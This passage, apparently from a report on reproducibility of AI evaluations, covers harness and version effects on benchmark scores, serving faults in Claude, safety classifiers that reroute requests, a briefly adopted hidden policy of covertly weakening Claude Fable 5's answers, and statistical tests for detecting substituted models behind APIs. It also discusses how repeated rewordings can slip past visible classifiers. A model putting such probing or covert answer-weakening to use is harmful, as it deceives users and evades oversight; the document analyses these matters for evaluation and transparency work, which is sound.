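| Released o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists several differences between the o3 preview and the released o3, based on OpenAI's statements. The released o3 was a different model that could also read images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It could not use as much computing power per question as the preview. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but had not trained the released model on them directly.

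These changes came together, so we can't attribute the fall from 76% to 53% to any one of them. ARC Prize said in December that it had not yet tested a version without the puzzle training, and that test would have shown how much the training contributed. Computing power mattered, since using 172 times as much raised the preview's score by about 12 points.

The table also leaves out the released model's highest setting, which returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got about 30 of those right (82%). Depending on the 63 missing answers, the full score could have been from 30% to 93%, a range that includes both preview scores. It would probably have been well below 93%, because the earliest answers were the most accurate and the missing puzzles tended to be ones that weaker settings also failed. ARC Prize rightly kept this result off its leaderboard. At medium effort, seven answers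 were missing and ARC Prize marked them wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been at most 60%.

This difference was declared by the time anyone could use the released model. OpenAI confirmed that the versions differed, and ARC Prize added a notice to the December article on the day of the release. ARC Prize also began calling the earlier version "o3-preview". Someone who had read only the original headline would still have expected too much of the released o3.

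### One model under two harnesses

The same model can get very different scores with different harnesses. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. Under it, Astra can keep only the notes it writes between requests. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

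| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings because each is the best its harness produced. Scores with the two harnesses differed by 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort. The harness mattered more than the effort setting, since Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at max effort.

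Both figures are valid. The Standard harness suits a comparison between companies, while the adapter suits a customer who wants to know what Astra can do with OpenAI's tools. ARC Prize declared this difference in configuration by publishing both figures with their conditions, and it says it will label each on its leaderboard. A drawback of the adapter for outside research is that ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning the adapter preserves, so testers cannot see part of what the model worked from.

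The misleading presentation came later, in the press. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web in its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, still a large improvement, but the mismatched figures suggested thirteen times.

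Other results need the same label. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, a figure that comes from the adapter. ARC Prize also tried a harness called PRO-LONG that let Astra write and run code, using tools the human players did not have. It warned that those results measured the model and its tools together.

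### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 changed the answers without any decision to supply a different model.

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancer sent requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, with a fix from 4 September |
| Servers gave high probability to tokens that made no sense | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | 25–28 August |
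| The same | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Software sometimes lost the likeliest tokens | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August to 4 September (12 September for Opus 3) |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts. Anthropic does not explain why those servers gave worse answers. At first the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load balancer change on 29 August made it more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.

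A standard test would probably have missed this. Suppose a researcher gave Sonnet 4 a 500-question test in mid-August, and the model normally got 80% right. About four questions would have reached the wrong servers, so the score could have fallen by at most 0.8 points, which is less than its standard error of 1.8 points. Even in the worst hour, a drop in accuracy from 80% to 60% on the affected questions would have lowered the total score by 3.2 points, which a single run could not clearly distinguish from chance.

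The fault affected users unevenly, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. One researcher might have had a long conversation in which most of the answers were degraded, while a colleague who repeated it saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. At its peak, the fault affected 0.18% of requests through Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% through Google's. Two teams could therefore both report testing Claude Sonnet 4 in late August but have different results because they bought access from different companies.

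The second fault was easier to see because it could insert Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer or obvious errors into code.

The third bug arose partly from numerical precision. Claude's software ranks possible tokens by probability, discards the very unlikely ones and picks among the rest. Anthropic stored the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips, carried out some steps in 32 bits. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008, for example, both round to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format, so one step treats them as tied while another ranks the first higher. These mismatches sometimes caused the software to drop the most likely token.

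Anthropic's engineers had first noticed the missing tokens in December 2024, in answers at temperature zero. Researchers often use this setting to make their results repeatable, because the model should always pick the most likely token. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong tokens, but only for some models and some batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

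Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its own tests had missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. In its first public notices, which Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, Anthropic said the first fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with a growing impact from 29 August. Willison also recalled an earlier fault that had affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic said on 12 September that it had found the causes. The full figures followed on 17 September.

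These faults were very probably accidental. Producing random Thai words doesn't save a company money, and Anthropic gave the compiler's engineers code that reproduced the third fault, so people outside the company could examine it. Anthropic says it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand or server load. Outsiders cannot confirm that from the answers alone, and a company that quietly lowered quality to save money at busy times could draw similar complaints.

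### Tests before release

Outside evaluators often study a model before its public release, when it may still change. Anthropic's June 2026 system card is unusually specific about which versions were tested. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is available to the public, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to selected partners. The card's results come from the final snapshots unless it says otherwise, but it says that external evaluators tested different iterations, some with harmlessness training (which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests) and some without. If two outside groups disagree about the model, the reason may be that they tested different versions.

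For several tests on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without harmlessness safeguards. The tests included expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and trials of how much access to the model improved people's work. This choice makes sense because testers learn little from a refusal about whether the model could have answered, and someone who defeated the safeguards or stole the weights would not face the same refusals.

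In a footnote, Anthropic says it did not directly compare this earlier version with the final Mythos 5, but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. Elsewhere in the card, it calls the earlier snapshot "representative", which seems to rest on the same reasonable but untested expectation. The missing comparison matters because Anthropic judged that the final model fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. When a model is that close to a threshold, even a modest gain between snapshots could change the conclusion.

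How far a result carries over depends on what the test measured:

- **Ability.** If the earlier version could do something dangerous, the final one probably can too, since further training seldom removes an ability completely. A failure carries over less well, because later training may have added the missing skill.
- **Refusals.** The refusal rate of a helpful-only version says almost nothing about the final model, since harmlessness training exists to change it.
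- **Behaviour with the same weights.** Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, the launch post, infers that Fable 5 will behave about as well as Mythos 5 because the underlying model is the same. This is sound when the extra safeguards stay inactive, but not when they hand the request to another model.

Developers could replace some of this inference with measurement by running the same tests on both versions. Suppose two snapshots attempt the same 200 tasks, get the same result on 190, and each solve five of the other ten. Their scores are equal, and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{10}/200$, or 1.6 percentage points, so a true difference of more than about 3 points is unlikely on similar tasks.

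Refusals would spoil such a comparison for many weapons questions. But Anthropic ran some automated tests related to novel weapons on the final Mythos 5, and these did not provoke refusals. Running them on the helpful-only version too would have let it compare the two versions directly. It would not have shown how each version performs over days of work with an expert, which is harder to repeat.

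### What researchers need to record

Another team can reproduce a finding, or work out why it no longer holds, only if the researchers kept a record of the whole arrangement:

- the exact model identifier, and the snapshot behind it if the provider reports one
- the company and product that supplied the access, with the date and time of every request
- the full prompts, including the system prompt, and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort
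- the harness code, the tools it offered and the rules for what it carried forward
- the number of attempts per task and how the researchers chose among them
- every raw answer, including errors and timeouts, and the code that graded them

It is easy to forget to log the time and route of each request. A researcher who had logged both could compare them with Anthropic's published dates and rerun only the suspect requests. A note such as "Claude Sonnet 4, August 2025" would not be detailed enough to show which results were reliable.

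A developer's description of its own tests can be wrong. In the weeks after publishing the system card, Anthropic corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark. It also corrected the description of another benchmark, which included a grading change that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the test. Anyone who tried to reproduce those results from the first edition would have used the wrong setting or grading, so a citation to a system card should include the edition's date.

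Researchers usually can't see which chip handled a request, what batch it was in or which software the server was running that day. They can spread their requests over several days and more than one provider, which makes a single fault less likely to affect every request. They can also repeat a small set of prompts throughout the study, since a change partway through may show up in the answers.

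## Requests rerouted or weakened by safeguards

Safeguards act on requests about particular subjects, unlike the faults in Claude, which affected requests on any subject. A safeguard can therefore change nearly every answer in one study and none in another. Repeating a study on another day won't help much, because the same questions will probably set off the same safeguard.

### From a flagged request to an answer

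A classifier scores how likely each request is to belong to a restricted category, such as planning a cyberattack, and the provider acts on any score above a threshold. Material the user never typed may also trigger a block. For Claude Fable 5, the check covers everything the model reads, including files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

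Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless ones. If 100 requests in a million are dangerous, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 95 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Many of the harmless ones will come from biologists and security researchers, whose ordinary work looks most like what the provider wants to stop.

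The provider can then refuse the request, fall back to another model, or alter the named model's behaviour before letting it answer.

| Provider's response | What the user receives | How the user can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An error or a message declining the request | From the response itself |
| Fallback with a notice | An answer labelled with the other model's name | From the label |
| Fallback without a notice | An ordinary-looking answer | From the logs, if they record which model answered |
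| Altered behaviour | An ordinary-looking answer under the expected name | Not from a single answer |

Researchers can count refusals, but a rerouted or weakened request still returns a plausible answer, which they may attribute to the wrong model or to the model's normal behaviour.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the response logs

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 5 February 2026). It was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, so OpenAI's own rules called for extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers screened for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber abilities.

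A week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, one user found that the model had become much slower during the afternoon and felt different to work with. The user turned on detailed logging and posted the result on the discussion site Hacker News as *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). In the log of a response from 12 February, the model's name was "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11".

This is good evidence of which model answered, but it doesn't show why the classifier flagged the user or how many other users it affected. OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic". It acknowledged that the classifiers might occasionally flag legitimate security work or unrelated activity, and asked users to report mistakes.

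In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user complained that false triggers were locking people out of the model. The thread also relays OpenAI's plan to tell users when it rerouted them and to link to a page where they could verify their identity and regain access. OpenAI had so far added these notices only to an early test version of its command-line program, and promised them for its other products within days.

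OpenAI applied some of these checks to whole accounts, and said it planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases. When a check applies to the whole account, one flagged request could change which model answers later, unrelated ones. Suppose a researcher runs 500 coding tasks, of which GPT-5.3-Codex would solve 70% and GPT-5.2 would solve 60%. If the account is rerouted to GPT-5.2 after task 200, the score comes out at 64%. The researcher can fix this by discarding the last 300 results, but only after noticing the model's name in the logs.

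OpenAI had a different rule for customers who used GPT-5.3-Codex through its API. The rule, as quoted in the forum thread, let OpenAI temporarily revoke their access and return an error with the code "cyber_policy". OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes much the same arrangement for the company's newer cyber models. Losing access can stop a study, but researchers who get an error won't mistake it for the model's answer.

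OpenAI described the rerouting in its documentation and left the true model name in the logs, so it looks like the company disclosed the restriction but hadn't finished adding notices, rather than tried to hide the substitution. Still, someone who used a product without the notice and never opened a log would have known no more than if OpenAI had hidden it.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

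Four months later, Anthropic announced a safeguard that it meant to hide from users. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, its launch post for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, described three sets of classifiers, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers so that it acquires some of Claude's abilities). Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell users every time. It reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

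A fourth safeguard appeared in the 319-page system card but not in the launch post's discussion of safeguards. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage. It covered requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. These interventions would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. Anthropic would instead make Fable 5 less effective at the task, using methods such as these:

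- **Prompt modification.** The provider's software changes the text before the model reads it. It could, for example, add an instruction to keep the answer general. The weights stay the same, but the model is answering a different prompt from the one the user sent.
- **Steering vectors.** As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, $h$, at each stage of the calculation. Engineers can average these lists over detailed answers and over vague ones, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction $v$. Replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model writes pushes its answer towards one style or the other, and $\alpha$ sets how hard.
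- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning.** Engineers train a small add-on and leave the original weights alone. In one common form, they replace a table of weights $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller tables. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ might hold 65,536 between them. A provider can keep one copy of the large model and switch the add-on in for flagged requests only.

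Each method changes the output distribution on flagged requests, but the response is still labeled Fable 5. Checking the model's name in a log, which exposed the GPT-5.3-Codex rerouting, would not have detected these changes.

Anthropic estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. At that rate, a researcher sending typical requests would have about one in 3,300 altered. But the share would be much higher for the affected organisations. If all organisations sent equal traffic and the altered requests all came from 0.1% of them, those organisations would have 30% of their requests altered. Organisations that build AI models probably send far more traffic than average, which would lower the share. At ten times the average traffic, it would be 3%, still a hundred times the overall rate.

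Anthropic disclosed in its system card that Fable 5 sometimes gave deliberately weakened answers, but did not identify those answers when it gave them.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic was concerned that recent models can speed up the development of their successors, and that other developers could use Fable 5 to build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that enforcing this through safeguards would avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms. In the revised card, Anthropic adds that it is still uncertain how severe the risk is.

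The policy drew criticism within hours, including from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Many said that a tool should either do what the user asks or decline openly. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly published models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models for his work "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

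Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected to the safeguard's aim as well as its secrecy. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Making the safeguard visible does not address his objection to its aim. Anthropic had a commercial interest in holding back competitors and may also have believed its safety argument, and its choice of safeguard is consistent with both motives.

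The secrecy was a particular problem for outside evaluation. The system card concludes that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, is not close to replacing Anthropic's own researchers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reached a consistent conclusion. Other outsiders checking this would have given the public model AI research tasks, and the hidden safeguard might have weakened some of its answers. They would then have underestimated the model's ability, which would have appeared to confirm Anthropic's conclusion. In dataset terms, the altered answers were missing not at random. There is no sign that Anthropic intended this effect.

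### The reversal

The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic abandoned the policy within 48 hours. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. In a statement that thezvi quotes, Anthropic promised that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 and that users would see this every time. It also warned that the visible safeguards would flag more harmless requests while the company improved the classifiers.

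The revised system card of 11 June describes what users see in different products:

- In Anthropic's apps, the request goes to the latest Opus model, and a notice names the model that answered.
- In the main API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a category for the refusal. Developers can choose to have an Opus model answer instead, in which case the response records the switch.
- In some other interfaces, fallback is automatic and users can't turn it off, but the software records an event each time.

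The card's changelog notes the replacement, but the original passage is gone, so readers who want its wording now depend on people who copied it, such as Willison. In a section on model welfare, Anthropic still describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It also reports there that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures that looked like distress. The launched version did not increase apparent distress, but the prototypes suggest that weakening a model without producing strange behaviour takes effort.

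### What visible fallback did to test scores

Visible fallback caused its own difficulties for people testing Fable 5, who had little time to deal with them because Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June under a US government directive. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from several independent testers. The table shows them alongside Anthropic's own figures for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks.

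| Test | Share blocked or rerouted | Score with Opus 4.8 filling in | Score by another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% | 64.9 | Not given |
| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond | 38% to 44% (inferred) | 93.18% | 55.56%, counting refusals as failures |
| Vals AI, overall index | Not given | 75.14% | 74.92%, counting refusals as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | 22.0% | 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone |
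| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% | 84.3% | 88.0% for Mythos 5 |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 came second or 94th depending on how Vals AI counted refusals. The classifiers covered most of biology and chemistry.

The two scores imply that Fable 5 left between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions unanswered. It left at least 37.6% because Opus 4.8 added correct answers to that many, and at most 44.4% because it answered 55.6% correctly itself. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it did answer, so its score of 55.6% doesn't suggest that it was bad at science.

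An average over many subjects can hide a near-total block in one of them. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused almost all biology and cybersecurity questions, but Vals AI's overall index moved by only 0.22 points, presumably because few of its questions were on restricted subjects.

In Agents' Last Exam, which sets long practical tasks, safeguards often switched a task from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 partway through. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done what. They reported a pass rate of 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for diverted tasks. The diverted tasks may simply have been harder, so the gap doesn't show that switching lowered the pass rate. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks had been diverted, the combined pass rate would be 21.0%, not 22.0%, so the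 evaluators probably used different counts or weights for the two results.

On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, Fable 5 84.3% and Mythos 5 88.0%, so the safeguards removed about 70% of the new model's lead over Opus 4.8. If the 20.9% of trials that fell back to Opus 4.8 had scored like Opus 4.8 and the rest like Mythos 5, Fable 5 would have scored 86.9%. The 2.6-point shortfall might reflect harder tasks, the disruption of changing models midway or, with 445 trials per model, chance.

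ARC Prize did not run its verified tests because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic promised not to train on the data, but ARC Prize declined to expose its private test set, which would lose its value if the questions leaked. The condition was fully declared and altered no answers, but it left the public without an independent result on a test that developers can't prepare for.

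### Which score answers which question

Let $f$ be the share of questions that the safeguards flag, and $a$ the named model's accuracy on the rest. On the flagged questions, let $b$ be the fallback model's accuracy and $c$ the accuracy that the named model would have had if the provider had let it answer. There are then three possible scores:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{with fallback} &= (1-f)\,a + f\,b\\
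\text{refusals as failures} &= (1-f)\,a\\
\text{without safeguards} &= (1-f)\,a + f\,c
\end{aligned}$$

The first score reflects what users of Anthropic's apps get by default. The second applies to developers who use the API without setting up fallback. The third matters for judging how dangerous the model itself is and what the provider can do with it.

The difference between scores with and without safeguards can be large or negligible. On GPQA Diamond, Anthropic measured 94.1% for Mythos 5, within a point of Vals AI's score for Fable 5 with fallback. The two tests may have used different settings, but the fallback model, Opus 4.8, was evidently about as good at these questions, so removing the safeguards would have raised the score by almost nothing. On Terminal-Bench, the gain was 3.7 points. Anthropic reports no separate score for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild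 a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers block the task.

Most outsiders can't measure $c$, because doing so requires access to Mythos 5. They can still measure Fable 5 on subjects that don't trigger the classifiers, so *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* goes too far in concluding that the safeguards have made direct measurement of the model's capabilities impossible. But the article is right that what a score with safeguards measures can change over time. Anthropic updated its biology classifier on 6 August 2026 in its own products, with other cloud services to follow. Biology requests can now fall back to Opus 5, a newer model than the one that answered in June. Repeating the GPQA test could therefore give a different result even if Fable 5's weights were identical.

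Anthropic's current rules can also lead testers into errors. In the apps, a conversation that switches to Opus stays there, so each test question needs a new conversation. Researchers can turn off automatic switching, which makes a blocked request pause and keeps the two models' answers separate. In the API, a blocked request returns the standard HTTP success code and lists the refusal as the reason the answer stopped. A program that checks only for error codes would store the result as a completed answer, and the grader would probably mark it wrong.

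### The case for and against invisible safeguards

Anthropic's main argument for secrecy was that people can probe a visible safeguard. Suppose one rewording in fifty gets a forbidden request past a classifier. Someone who tries 100 rewordings has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works, and if every blocked attempt brings a notice, they will know which ones worked. To resist this, the provider has to widen the classifier to block similar wordings, which also catches more innocent requests. With a hidden safeguard, the same person gets 100 answers under the same model name and has to work out which are good. The classifier can therefore stay narrow, which Anthropic hoped would let it release the model quickly with few false positives.

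This argument is sound, but it is weakest for the people Anthropic most wanted to stop. According to thezvi, the company said its main targets were foreign adversaries. An experienced team can test whether the training code it receives works, or put the same question to several models. A student who can't judge the code is more likely to be misled by it.

When safeguards are hidden, users also can't tell a block from an ordinary failure. Suppose Fable 5 normally gets 20% of questions about training systems wrong, and a hidden intervention alters 10% of these requests and raises the error rate on them to 60%. The overall error rate is then 24%, and a wrong answer has a one in four chance of coming from an altered request. The user can't tell whether to rephrase the question, switch models or give up on the approach. A researcher would report 24% as the model's error rate. With visible fallback,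 the researcher could exclude the flagged requests and measure the normal error rate of 20%.

People can't appeal a block they don't know about. Anthropic asks users to report mistaken flags and uses the reports to improve its classifiers. Users would have filed few such reports about a hidden classifier even if it made many mistakes, so outsiders had no good way to check the claim of few false positives. thezvi notes that many people on Twitter were confident the true rate of intervention was well above 0.03%, but individual answers could not have shown whether they were right.

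Secretly weakening answers can also make users doubt many more requests than the safeguard affects. thezvi argues that openly downgrading 0.3% of requests would do less harm than secretly weakening 0.03%, if the secrecy makes people doubt 3% of their requests. These numbers are only illustrative, but a request flagged by mistake under the open policy still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, labelled as such, which seems less harmful than an unreliable answer that the user trusts.

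On the other side, thezvi also makes the fair point that all AI companies already use training to inhibit some answers in ways that users can't see. For research, though, this isn't quite equivalent to a change that applies only when a classifier fires. Such a change can leave the tester's requests unaffected and still alter the answers someone else gets, whereas training changes the model that everyone receives, so a tester who samples the relevant subject will measure its effects.

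Providers can also discourage probing by banning accounts or reserving the model for approved users, both of which thezvi prefers to hidden weakening. Anthropic now charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, including those about biology and frontier model development, partly to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. This makes repeated attempts more expensive, and Anthropic still tells users when it blocks a request, but researchers who want to measure the classifiers' error rates also have to pay.

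## Statistical tests against a trusted copy

When a provider changes a model without changing its name, the change may show only in the model's answers. Researchers can check for this most directly with open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Many companies sell access to these models through their own APIs. A researcher can run the published weights on a trusted machine and compare its answers with the API's. The companies have a financial reason to substitute a smaller or quantized model, which is cheaper to run.

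### False alarms and power

The null hypothesis is that the API is faithful, meaning that its output distribution, $Q$, is the same as the trusted copy's, $P$, for every prompt in a chosen collection. The tester measures the difference between a sample of answers from the API and one from the trusted copy, then calculates the p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is below a level fixed in advance, often 0.05, the tester flags the API.

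A test raises a false alarm when it flags an API that matches the trusted copy. The chosen significance level limits how often this happens. Power is the probability of flagging an API that differs from the copy. Judging a test requires both figures, because a test that never flags anything has no false alarms but also no power.

Suppose a tester asks both sources 200 times for a random number between 1 and 100. The trusted copy answers "42" in 60 trials (30%) and the API in 40 (20%). Together they gave this answer in 25% of trials, so the difference in standard errors is

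$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.20}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times \left(\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{200}\right)}} \approx 2.3$$

and the two-sided p-value is about 0.02.

That would be decent evidence if the tester had asked only this question. But a tester who tries 20 independent questions on an honest API has about a one in three chance of getting at least one p-value this low. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.05/20, or 0.0025, so the result is no longer significant. The tester can then collect fresh answers to the suspicious question. If the true rates are 30% and 20%, 1,000 answers from each source should give a z of about 5, whereas a chance difference will probably disappear.

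Choosing the threshold after seeing the data causes a similar problem. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) examined whether two APIs that count a prompt's tokens the same way serve related models. Its rule was perfect on the examples used to develop it, but on new examples it recognised only half of the related pairs it could assess.

### Model Equality Testing

Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so the tester can't simply count them. Gao and colleagues handle this in four steps:

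1. **Collect answers.** Their main experiments used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. They drew about ten answers per prompt from each source, or 250 in total from each.
2. **Compare pairs of answers.** A kernel is a function that scores how similar two items are. Their preferred one, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" would score 2.
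3. **Compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).** This compares the similarity of answers within each source with their similarity across the two sources.
4. **Shuffle the labels.** The tester pools the answers, randomly relabels them as "trusted" or "API", and recomputes the discrepancy. Doing this 1,000 times shows how large it gets by chance. If 12 of the shuffles match or exceed the real value, the p-value is about 0.012.

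If $x$ and $x'$ are two answers from the trusted copy and $y$ and $y'$ are two from the API, the formula for the third step is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

where $E$ means the average over random pairs. For example, suppose the trusted copy answers "42" 30% of the time and "37" otherwise, while the API answers "42" 20% of the time and "37" otherwise. The kernel is 1 for matching answers and 0 for different ones. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.58, two from the API with probability 0.68, and one from each with probability 0.62. So $\text{MMD}^2$ is 0.58 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.62, or 0.02. If both sources had the same distribution, it would be exactly 0.

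With the Hamming kernel, the calculation amounts to comparing how often each token appears at each position. It can therefore miss some differences however many answers the tester collects. Suppose one model writes "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half, while another model splits evenly between "red bus" and "blue car". Each word appears at each position equally often in both models, so the discrepancy is zero. Other kernels would catch this difference, but they need far more answers. With a kernel that scores only identical answers, for instance, a small sample may contain no matches.

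Gao and colleagues accepted that weakness because the Hamming kernel worked best on realistic changes. With about ten answers per prompt, its median power was 77.4% against quantized models and models with watermarks, which are statistical patterns that let the provider recognise the text later. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but few users would mind that change. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples. This worked even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia text, so a tester doesn't always need to guess what a provider trained the model on.

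### Results from 31 endpoints

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, run by nine companies, that each served one of four Llama models. To avoid penalising companies for using ordinary 16-bit weights, they compared each endpoint with a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy of the model and rejected it only if it differed from both. They set the false alarm level at 1%, repeated each test on ten samples, and failed an endpoint if at least half the tests rejected it.

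Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Groq had two failures, and Fireworks and Replicate had one each. Perplexity's version of the smaller Llama 3 model differed from the published weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The Perplexity version's answers to a given prompt also seemed less varied than the trusted copy's.

These failures are good evidence that the outputs differed, but they reveal little about why. A company could have quantized or fine-tuned the model, or applied the sampling settings incorrectly. Only Fireworks and Together AI had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Together AI had disclosed quantization but still passed every test, so its changes were either small or of a kind the test missed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI, and says that no tested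 company saw the work before publication.

The choice of prompts also affected the results. Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B passed with Wikipedia text but failed on coding tasks and ordinary instructions. A pass therefore applies only to the prompts in the test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same method on unofficial resellers of AI models, repeats this caution. Testing more kinds of prompts is affordable, since auditing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

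### The rank-based uniformity test

A provider could recognise a tester who sends the same prompt ten times and route those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending each prompt to the API only once. The prompts come from real conversations, so the requests look like normal traffic. The tester then runs each prompt 100 times on the trusted copy, on their own machine.

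The tester then has the trusted copy score all 101 answers. At each step of an answer, the copy ranks the possible tokens from most to least likely, and the answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. An answer that always uses the most likely token scores 0, and answers with less likely tokens score higher.

The API's answer gets a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the 100 local answers that score lower, with ties broken at random. If it scores higher than 83 of them, its rank is 0.83. An API that serves the same model should produce each rank equally often, so 100 prompts should give about ten ranks between 0 and 0.1, ten between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. If too many ranks fall near 1, the API is returning text that is unusual for the trusted copy. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard procedure, converts any unevenness in the ranks into a p-value.

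Zhu and colleagues compared their test with MMD, giving each 100 API requests. They varied the share of answers supplied by a quantized substitute from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's power over this range. A test that flagged APIs at random 5% of the time would score 0.05.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
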